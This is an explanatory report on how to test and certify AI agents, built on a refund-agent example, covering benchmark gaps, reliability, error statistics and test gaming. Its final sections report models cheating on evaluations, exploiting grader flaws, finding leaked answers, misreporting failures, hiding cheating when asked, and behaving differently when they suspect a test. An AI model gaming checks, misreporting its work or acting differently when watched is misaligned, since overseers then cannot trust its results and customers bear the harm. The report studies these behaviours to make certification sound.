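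Tests that use real work tend to give much lower scores than the tests in developers' announcements. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt without help. The leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees.

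That doesn't mean the models could take over 65% of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every one of these tasks, and somebody would have had to find the mistakes. Some of the mistakes were serious. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A checklist can easily hide an error like that when the agent earns most of the points.

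*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.2, did better than its predecessor, meeting about 82% of the requirements. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, the same as its predecessor. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. The test is harder than it looks because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed basic chart-making once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and now partly automates that step. A certification scheme that drops mastered tasks will understate how much of the job an agent can do.

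The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as product designs and games. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that when the index launched in October 2025, a panel judged the best agent's work acceptable on only 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer.

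Agents show a similar shortfall in software work. FrontierCode 2.0, released by the coding company Cognition in October 2026, grades a change by whether the program's maintainers would accept it. Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses private code from real companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Fable 5.1 did best, solving the task in 38.8% of its attempts, but that figure is rough because the benchmark has only ten tasks.

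Part of the gap between the scores comes from difficulty. A whole freelance project may be harder than an OSWorld task even for a person, so the fall from 72.6% to 21% isn't due to realism alone. Still, the gap means that a buyer can't estimate how an agent would do at work by taking a standard amount off the developer's score.

An agent can also fail these tests without doing harm. A client who rejects a clumsy game design, for example, loses some time. The results are good evidence of how well competence scores generalize, but much weaker evidence of how often an agent would pay the wrong person.

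### Working under supervision

Testers can also try the agent on current requests. In what Jabbour and colleagues call a shadowing study, people can evaluate the agent's output but don't act on it. A shop could go further and have staff approve each decision before it takes effect, as Utah did with prescriptions. This mostly requires staff time. Checking 2,000 refunds at two minutes each takes about 67 hours.

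Live work produces surprises that no test designer would invent, but testers can't control when they occur. Luong Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank, where it screened new customers against sanctions lists. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations list, because a misconfigured rule stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. Simulated testing flagged the faulty rule. Such errors are easy to miss in live work because the bank accepts the customer and nobody complains.

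The refund agent could have the same trouble with María López and Maria Lopez. A small shop might wait months for two customers with such similar names to ask for refunds in the same week, while a simulation can produce fifty pairs in an afternoon. So live work can't replace simulation, although it can show testers what to simulate next.

Supervision also changes what the test measures. Staff who have approved 400 correct refunds in a row may not read the next one closely. Adding a person doesn't always improve results. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. The tester should record what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it, because otherwise the test will measure the agent and its supervisor together.

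### Does the better agent still come out ahead?

A shop choosing between two agents only has to know which is better, and their test scores could show that even if both were far too high. An insurer setting a premium needs to know the actual number of harmful errors per 1,000 refunds.

Agents' scores on ordinary tests clearly don't carry over to real work. Their ranking carries over somewhat better, at least when the agents are far apart. Epoch AI merges many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Fable 5.2 scores 174 and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each score 169. The order is the same on the Remote Labor Index, but there the five-point lead corresponds to a doubling, with Fable 5.2 scoring twice the roughly 21% that the other two each reach.

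The order is much less dependable among close competitors. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on the same index but scored 17 points lower on Epoch's own work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. So even two sets of realistic tasks can rank the same models differently.

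It also depends on the job. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A company that wanted a coding agent and looked only at the general score would have picked the wrong one. In the British medical experiment, Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming conditions from a written case, but mentioned a relevant condition most often when talking to people. (The differences in conversation were small enough to be chance.)

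For a task-specific certificate, this suggests comparing agents only on the job they will do, and treating small differences as ties. If agents rank in the same order on the examination as on that job, the ranking can partly substitute for an estimate of each agent's error rate. Suppose one refund agent has worked in shops for a year with an acceptable number of harmful errors. The tester can give it the examination and use its score as a reference. A new agent that scores clearly higher is probably at least as safe, even if nobody knows how to convert scores into error rates. But this only works if the examination measures harm, and nearly all the rankings above are based on work completed.

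### Getting it right every time

An agent that handles 95% of requests correctly has only a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting 20 independent requests in a row right. At 99% per request, the chance is 82%.

The average also doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same requests each time. Suppose two agents both get 90% of requests right. The steady one always succeeds at 90 kinds of request and always fails at the other ten. The erratic one has a 10% chance of failing on any request. If each request is tested once, both agents score about 90%. If each is tested five times, the steady agent gets all five right for 90% of requests, and the erratic one for only about 59%. The shop can send the steady agent's ten bad kinds of request to staff, but it can't do this for the erratic one, which could fail on any request.

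Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this separately from average success. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets: the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors, and 165 general tasks that involve searching the web and handling files. For each task, they calculated

consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four successes and a failure score 0.36, and a task that fails half the time scores 0. Five failures also score 1. That may look odd, but it is sensible as long as the buyer sees the success rate too, since an agent that always fails at something is easy to plan around.

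Over two years of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. The figures may be out of date, because the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors.

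Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each request five ways and, in separate runs, made tools fail at random. Most models handled the broken tools well. They differed much more in how well they handled rewording, which is worrying for an agent that has to treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" alike. In the British experiment, two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain to a chatbot. It correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

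Developers can make an agent look better by choosing how to report repeated tries. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tries has a 99% chance of solving a task at least once in five independent tries, but only an 8% chance of solving it all five times. The first figure is useful if somebody checks the attempts and keeps the best one. A shop whose agent sends out refunds on the first attempt needs the second figure, or at least the plain success rate.

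An erratic agent is less dangerous if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, because it can pass those cases to staff. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the models how confident they were. Newer models' average confidence matched their success rates better than older models' did. But if an agent reports 90% confidence in every refund and gets 90% of them right, its average matches perfectly and staff still can't tell which refunds to check. The shop needs the agent to report lower confidence in the refunds it gets wrong. Newer models had generally improved at this on the customer-service tasks, but not on the general tasks.

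### Scoring harm separately

An agent can make a harmful error on the way to a correct result. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong Maria Lopez $80 and emails her a confirmation with the right one's order and address. It then notices the mistake, reverses the payment and pays the right customer. A test that checks only the final records would find them correct and mark the request as a success, even though the first Maria still has the other customer's details.

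The tester therefore has to examine everything the agent did and mark completion and harm separately. Rabanser and colleagues did this for the customer-service tasks by having an AI model read the full record of each run and look for four kinds of violation: making changes without authorisation, charging or refunding the wrong amount, failing to verify the customer's identity, and letting the customer talk the agent out of a policy. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is similar to the permitted but mistaken payment that AIUC-1's outside tests could miss.

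The severity of harm matters as well as how often it happens. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors graded 888 chatbot answers to patients' questions. Depending on the chatbot, they marked 21.6% to 43.2% of answers as problematic, but only 5% to 13% as unsafe. Llama had the highest rate of problematic answers but tied with GPT-4o for the highest rate of unsafe ones. A buyer's comparison of the chatbots could therefore depend on which rate they saw.

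It is tempting to combine frequency and severity into one number. Rabanser and colleagues give each task with a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its worst violation, and calculate

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those violations).

Suppose two refund agents are each tested on 1,000 requests. One breaks a rule in 56 requests, always in a minor way, such as sending the wrong email template. The other breaks a rule in 14, each time by sending a customer's address to a stranger. Both score 0.986 because the formula counts four minor violations as one serious one. Few shops would consider sending four wrong templates as bad as disclosing one customer's address.

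Because averages can hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint. If the certificate gives a count of each kind of harmful error, as in the scope statement above, the certifier can set a limit for each, and the shop can decide for itself how many wrong templates are as bad as one leaked address.

People can't read the records of 20,000 test requests to find the errors, and AI judges make mistakes too. In Epoch's November tests, models preferred their own work to better work by people. When harm is rare, even a good judge can flag more harmless requests than harmful ones. If the agent makes 2 harmful errors in 1,000 requests and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 10 false alarms. A person can easily check a dozen flagged cases, but won't see any harmful errors the judge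 missed. To estimate how many it misses, the tester can plant known errors in some records and count how many the judge finds.

An ordinary program can find some kinds of harm without a judge. It can search the log for every payment to a card that didn't pay for the order, every refund above the price, and every email to an address not on the order, including those the agent later corrected. Promises are harder to find because the agent can phrase an offer of compensation in many ways, so the tester should spend the money for human readers on checking for them.

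## Setting the pass mark and the number of trials

Suppose a tester gives the refund agent 3,000 realistic requests and finds no harmful errors in the logs. The agent's true error rate may still be above zero. An agent that makes one harmful error in 10,000 requests would handle 3,000 requests without one about three times in four. The tester has to work out how high the true rate could be and decide whether that is low enough for a certificate.

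### What a clean record proves

If an agent makes a harmful error on each request with probability p, and the requests are independent, the chance of n requests without an error is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Showing at 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without an error. An agent with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record over that many trials. The share of agents with clean records that are below the limit also depends on how many unsafe agents developers submit, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

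Many safety tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving none across all 520. A clean result therefore shows only that the rate of harmful answers is probably below 1 in 174. Kaur doesn't dismiss such tests, since 299 clean trials are enough to show a rate below 1 in 100.

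A tester who allows no errors will also refuse many good agents. An agent that makes one harmful error in 2,000 requests has half the error rate that a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. Allowing a few errors in a longer test gives such an agent a better chance of passing, without making it easier for an agent exactly at the limit to pass.

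| Harmful errors allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that an agent with a rate of 1 in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% |

Looser targets need far fewer trials, but the number rises in much the same way with each failure allowed. *CORE-RL* (2026), on software that learns by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The tester has to fix the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before starting. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep adding trials until the result looks good.

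KPMG announced its certificate after more than 900 technical tests but did not report the number of failures, so the figures here are illustrative, not published results for any certified agent. If an agent passed 900 independent tests for one kind of failure, the upper limit on the rate of that failure would be about 0.33%, or 1 in 300. If the tester spread the 900 tests evenly over ten kinds of failure, each kind would get 90 tests, and passing them all would give a limit of about 3.3%. The tester could be wrong about any of the ten limits, so being 95% confident in all of them at once requires 99.5% confidence in each, which raises each limit to about 5.7%.

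Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by concentrating on difficult requests. Suppose that 1 refund request in 500 involves two customers with similar names. A random sample of 3,000 requests would include only about six of these. If the tester instead writes 600 of them and the agent handles all 600 correctly, its error rate on such requests is probably below 0.5%. Since only 1 real request in 500 is of this kind, mix-ups between similar names should affect fewer than about 1 in 100,000 requests overall. A random sample would need about 300,000 error-free trials to show the same thing. But the tester has to know how common similar names are, and the 600 trials don't show how often the agent makes errors with other causes.

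### When 3,000 trials are worth 441

These formulas assume independent trials, but testers often write a scenario and then vary it. Suppose a tester writes 30 variants of each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, a customer returns a coat with a torn sleeve, and the variants change the name, the price and the wording. If the agent handles the first variant correctly, it will probably handle most of the others too, so the tester learns less from another variant than from a new scenario.

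The standard correction is the design effect, which Kish introduced in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). With m variants per scenario,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. It is 0 if the variants are no more alike than unrelated requests, and 1 if all variants of a scenario always turn out the same way. With 30 variants and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 3,000 trials are worth about 441 independent ones (3,000 / 6.8), and the upper limit for a clean record rises from 0.10% to about 0.68%.

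Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the formula for a clean record is only a rule of thumb, and recommends a model in which the error rate varies between scenarios. A common version of that model, the beta-binomial, gives a limit of about 0.33% here. But if the agent makes no errors in most scenarios and errs a fifth of the time in a few, the limit is about 0.6%. The tester can't tell from a clean record which pattern is right, so 0.68% is the safer figure to put on a certificate.

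A correlation of 0.2 may be optimistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question in a set of general tasks and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. It repeated identical questions and measured correct answers, so the correlation could differ for reworded refund requests and for harmful errors. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied the people AI models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 responses gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. But *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studied errors in the notes that agents keep for themselves, found a correlation of just 0.077.

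Adding variants of the same scenario soon helps very little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that repeated results on one item can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent results, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five per scenario, so 100 scenarios can't be worth more than 500 independent trials, even with a thousand variants each. With 30 variants each, the tester would need 679 scenarios, and more than 20,000 trials, to match 2,995 independent ones. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with typical figures, 400 runs spread over 100 questions give a standard error 68% smaller than 400 runs over ten.

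### What each mistake costs

The limit of 1 in 1,000 used so far is arbitrary. A tester can choose a better one by weighing the harm of certifying an unsafe agent against the harm of refusing a safe one.

Take the 100 refund agents from the start, of which 70 are safe (1 harmful error per 1,000 requests) and 30 are unsafe (20 per 1,000), and suppose each would handle a million requests a year. Without an agent, staff would do the work and make 2 harmful errors per 1,000. The agent saves 25 cents per request. (All these figures are invented.)

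If a harmful error costs $50 on average, refusing a safe agent costs $300,000 a year, made up of $250,000 in lost savings and $50,000 for the 1,000 extra errors that staff make. Certifying an unsafe agent costs $650,000 a year, which is $900,000 for its 18,000 extra errors minus the $250,000 it saves. If a harmful error costs $200 on average, perhaps because more of them expose a customer's address, refusing a safe agent costs $450,000 a year and certifying an unsafe one costs $3.35 million.

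The table shows what happens if the tester gives each agent 200 independent requests.

| Errors allowed in 200 requests | Safe agents refused | Unsafe agents certified | Yearly cost at $50 per error | Yearly cost at $200 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 0.5 | $4.2 million | $7.5 million |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | $2.1 million | $9.5 million |
| 2 | 0.1 | 7.1 | $4.6 million | $23.7 million |

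The best pass mark is one error if errors cost $50, and none if they cost $200. Kaur gives a general rule that leads to the same answer. The tester should certify an agent only if its result is sufficiently less likely to come from an unsafe agent than from a safe one, and the ratio between the two likelihoods must be no more than

1 / (cost ratio × prior odds).

The cost ratio is the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false fail. The prior odds are the odds that the agent is unsafe before the test, here 30 to 70. An unsafe agent is 0.44 times as likely as a safe one to make exactly one error in 200 requests. The rule allows this likelihood ratio to be as high as 1.08 when errors cost $50, so the agent passes, but only 0.31 when they cost $200, so it fails.

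Moving the pass mark makes one mistake rarer and the other more common, but running more trials reduces both. With 1,000 requests and up to six errors allowed, the tester would make fewer than one wrong decision per 5,000 agents. 1,000 requests are enough only because the unsafe agents make errors 20 times as often as the safe ones. It takes roughly 16,000 independent trials to tell an agent that makes 1 harmful error per 1,000 requests from one that makes 2, with about a 5% chance of each mistake.

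The number of requests a year affects how much testing is worth paying for, but not the best pass mark in this example, because it multiplies both costs equally. At a million requests a year and $50 per error, increasing the test from 200 trials to 1,000 saves about $21,000 per agent submitted. At 10,000 requests a year, the same increase saves about $210.

The number of requests matters more directly when the limit is on total harm. If a regulator will tolerate at most 100 leaked addresses a year, an agent that handles a million requests a year can leak an address in at most 1 in 10,000 of them. Showing that it meets this limit takes 29,956 trials without a leak. An agent that handles ten million requests a year needs about ten times as many trials.

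The calculation also assumes that both mistakes last a year. But a developer whose safe agent fails can usually resubmit it within weeks, while an unsafe agent with a certificate may keep working until somebody notices the harm. This difference is a reason to set a stricter pass mark than one based on the yearly figures.

### Better than people, or below a fixed limit?

At $50 per error, the shop would break even with an agent that made 7 harmful errors per 1,000 requests. That is 5 more than staff make, and those 5 would cost $250, which is what the agent saves over 1,000 requests at 25 cents each. But the shop keeps the savings while its customers bear much of the harm. A certifier who wants to protect customers could instead require the agent to do no worse than the staff it replaces, or set a limit that doesn't depend on how staff perform.

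The argument for comparing agents with people is that a very strict limit can do harm by keeping out an agent that is already an improvement on people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a scenario in which Americans can buy self-driving cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars improve over time and save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070.

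The public may not accept that comparison. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes a former head of Volkswagen as saying that cutting Germany's roughly 3,200 annual road deaths to 320 would still be a disaster if driverless cars caused those 320.

The human error rate is also hard to measure, and it can change. Kalra and Paddock (2016) note in *Driving to Safety* that US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that official figures may miss a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes. Similarly, a shop that learns of its staff's wrong refunds only through complaints will underestimate their error rate. If it bases an agent's pass mark on that rate but checks every payment the agent makes, the standard will be too strict. A fair comparison would give staff and agent the same requests and count their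 errors in the same way.

It makes sense to compare the refund agent with human staff on errors the shop can correct, such as a $5 overpayment, but to set a fixed limit for leaked addresses, because leaking them as often as staff do may still be unacceptable.

Whatever the pass mark, the certificate should also state how many errors the agent made and in how many requests. A shop whose errors cost $50 and one whose errors cost $200 should make different decisions about an agent that made one error in 200 requests, and a plain "pass" would mislead one of them. An insurer can use the count to set a premium. But buyers also need the upper limit on the error rate, because small differences in the count mean little. An agent with 2 errors in 3,000 requests isn't clearly safer than one with 5.

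The certificate must also explain what counts as a trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had generated five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report didn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

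### Disasters too rare to test for

Suppose the shop most fears that the agent will send the whole customer database to a stranger, and would tolerate this at most once in ten million requests, or once in ten years. Showing a rate this low takes about 30 million trials without a leak. At 20,000 trials a night, the test would last four years, by which time the developer would surely have replaced the agent. The simulation would also have to reproduce every rare combination of events that could cause a leak.

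Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why better statistics can't solve this problem. If a program has run for some time without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for a further period without failing is

past period / (past period + further period).

A system that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By this reasoning, a tester would need about a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion, which Bloomfield and Rushby note is around 115,000 years.

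Self-driving cars have the same problem at less extreme rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars killed people 20% less often than human drivers, showing the difference reliably would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

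A low failure rate per attempt is also less reassuring when somebody can keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, each of which an agent has tried ten times and always failed. The tester wants to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The record supports this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

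The same reasoning applies to an impostor who has to fool the refund agent at four points in a conversation. A shop that makes the impostor start again after each refusal gets much more reassurance from the same test. But the calculation assumes that the impostor's odds of success at each step are never higher in real use than in the test, and an impostor who learns from each refusal could easily violate it.

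### What to add to the trials

The most effective addition is an enforced permission, like the payment tool's $200 limit. If the database tool only shows the agent the logged-in customer's orders, the agent can't send anyone the whole database. The tester then has to check a small, conventional piece of software instead of running 30 million trials. Littlewood and Strigini report that under British nuclear industry guidelines, no one may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers have to use separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further.

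A separate mechanism helps less if it fails in the same cases as the agent. Suppose the agent sends 1 refund in 1,000 to the wrong person, and a second AI model checks each payment and misses 1 error in 1,000. If their failures were independent, 1 refund in a million would go to the wrong person. But both models may confuse the same two customers called Maria Lopez. If the checker misses 1 in 10 of the errors the agent actually makes, 1 refund in 10,000 goes to the wrong person. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program. A simple rule that compares card numbers is therefore probably a better check on the agent than another model that reads the same conversation.

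Releasing the agent in stages limits how much harm it can do before anyone has much evidence. Utah did this by having doctors approve the first 250 patients' renewals. The formula from Littlewood and Strigini gives a rough guide to the size of each stage. By that formula, an agent that has completed 3,000 clean trials has a 91% chance of handling another 300 requests without a serious error, but only a 9% chance of handling another 30,000.

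Expanding faster requires other grounds for confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method by which engineers who are already 95% confident that a system has no faults can expect a clean record to continue for about ten times as long. This confidence comes from understanding the design thoroughly, which they consider infeasible for today's AI. They also report the safety researcher Koopman's objection that early users bear more of the risk, and reply that this is acceptable if the risk is tolerable at every stage. A refund scheme could start with a $20 limit so that the first shops have less to lose.

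Safety engineers combine these kinds of evidence in a structured argument called a safety case or assurance case. They start with a claim about the whole system, divide it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that refunds can't cost the shop more than $5,000 a day. One smaller claim is that the payment tool enforces the limit, and the evidence is a code review and a test. Another is that the agent has no other way to give away money, and the evidence is its list of permissions. The new tool for sending store credit would make that last claim false, and anyone could see this by comparing the argument with the new list of tools, without running a trial.

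Such arguments need frequent updates because the agent changes often. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes attaching machine-readable safety claims to each component, so that software can block a release when a required claim lacks support. This is so far only a prototype.

A safety case can't make weak evidence strong, though. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n uses so far. If nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next use will also succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). A developer whose last eight agents all proved safe could therefore be only 90% confident that the ninth is safe. They find that adding a clean test record improves this only modestly, and the result still falls far short of what is needed for the rarest disasters.

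## Keeping developers and agents from gaming the test

The calculations so far assume that an unsafe refund agent passes only by luck. But a certificate is worth money, so developers have a reason to look for ways to raise an agent's score without making customers safer, and some agents find such ways on their own.

### The hundred agents again

In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 refund agents were unsafe, and the test passed 95% of the safe agents and 20% of the unsafe ones. Suppose gaming raises the pass rate for unsafe agents to 70%. Then 66.5 safe agents and 21 unsafe ones pass, so 21 of the 87.5 certified agents (24%) are unsafe, compared with 8.3% without gaming.

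With the same invented error rates as before (1 harmful error per 1,000 refunds for safe agents, 20 for unsafe ones), certified agents average 5.6 harmful errors per 1,000 refunds when the test is gamed. The average was 2.6 when the test wasn't gamed and 6.7 with no test at all, so gaming removes nearly three quarters of the benefit.

The tester might not notice. A tester who still believes that only 20% of unsafe agents pass will calculate from the 87.5% pass rate that 10 of the 100 agents were unsafe, since (0.95 − 0.875) / 0.75 = 0.10. The tester will then conclude that only 2.3% of certified agents are unsafe, about a tenth of the true share. A rising pass rate could mean that developers are building better agents or that they have learned to beat the test, and the tester can't tell which from the pass rate alone.

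### Leaked questions

The simplest way to beat a test is to train on its questions. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, was a standard measure of coding agents until February 2026, when OpenAI, which had helped create it, stopped reporting scores on it. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes using one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the wording for some of the problems, and Google's model could do so when given only a problem's identification number.

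OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the grader required a setting that the problem didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's history.

The problems and their solutions were on the public web, where developers collect training data, so this could happen without anyone cheating. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

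Developers can also gain a lot by training on questions similar to the test's. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between two anonymous answers. When they increased the Arena's share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

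If the test requests resemble real customers' requests, an agent that practises on similar ones should get better at the job, so not all practice is gaming. But training on the test requests themselves can inflate an agent's score. On the test of 200 requests that allows one harmful error, an agent that makes 20 harmful errors per 1,000 requests passes about 9% of the time. If its developer has trained it to handle 160 of those 200 requests perfectly, it passes 81% of the time, even though its error rate with new customers may not have changed.

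An agent with web access might find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information online, have leaked onto the web. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 identified which test it was taking and obtained the answers.

### Submitting until one passes

Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. To see how much this practice could raise a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a second model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the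 researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking, but that can't explain why identical copies got different scores. The difference could be due to chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points.

Suppose a refund agent gets 90% of requests right and the test has 200 requests. The standard error of its score is then about 2.1 percentage points. The developer submits identical copies of the agent and reports the best result. The last column gives the chance that an unsafe agent passes at least once if it has a 20% chance of passing each attempt.

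| Attempts | Average best score | Chance that an unsafe agent passes at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 91.2% | 36% |
| 5 | 92.5% | 67% |
| 10 | 93.3% | 89% |
| 27 | 94.2% | 99.8% |

So five or six attempts are enough to produce the 70% in the hundred-agent example, without leaks or tricks. The table assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent with a fault that the test always catches would fail every time.

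A longer test also makes retaking it less useful. If the test has 1,000 requests and allows up to six errors, an agent that averages 20 harmful errors per 1,000 requests has only about a 0.1% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

The developer may also submit a version that it never intends to sell. According to Singh and colleagues, nothing guaranteed that the version in the public ranking was the one available to customers. They cite press coverage of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had entered in a version tuned for conversation. A developer of refund agents could easily submit a version instructed to pass every slightly doubtful case to staff, then relax the instructions once certified because shops complain about the extra work.

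### Faults in the grader

If the grader counts a refund as complete when the order record has the status "refunded", an agent that can edit that record can get full marks by changing the status without paying the customer.

Faults like this are common. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an AI tool that searches for such faults and ran it on ten popular agent tests. The tool found 219 separate flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the tests without solving any tasks. The most damaging flaws were in tests where the agent and the grader shared a workspace, or where the grader relied on results that the agent could alter.

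The tool was looking for faults, so its success doesn't show how often ordinary agents exploit them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides better evidence on that. Every model the institute checked for cheating tried it in some of the institute's hacking tests, though nobody had prompted them to. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less than others. Asking the models about it afterwards was unreliable, because they didn't always admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

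Cheating can leave a tester with no usable result. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

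Before the test begins, a certifier should decide how to count cheating. Recording it as a harmful error in its own right makes sense for a safety certificate, because an agent that edits an order record to satisfy a grader might do the same in a shop, leaving the customer waiting for money that the shop believes it has paid.

### When an agent suspects a test

Test awareness is when a model recognizes that it is probably being tested. An agent that recognizes this might take more care during the test than it does with customers.

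Recent models very often consider that they might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a British government test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

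In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes a narrower measure from Anthropic, which uses a model's internal activity to estimate how often it treats a situation as a test and lets that influence a real choice. Mythos 5.2 seemed to do this in 43% of audit transcripts, and three other recent Claude models in 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no information about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. A certifier would need that information to judge whether test results predict behavior in real use.

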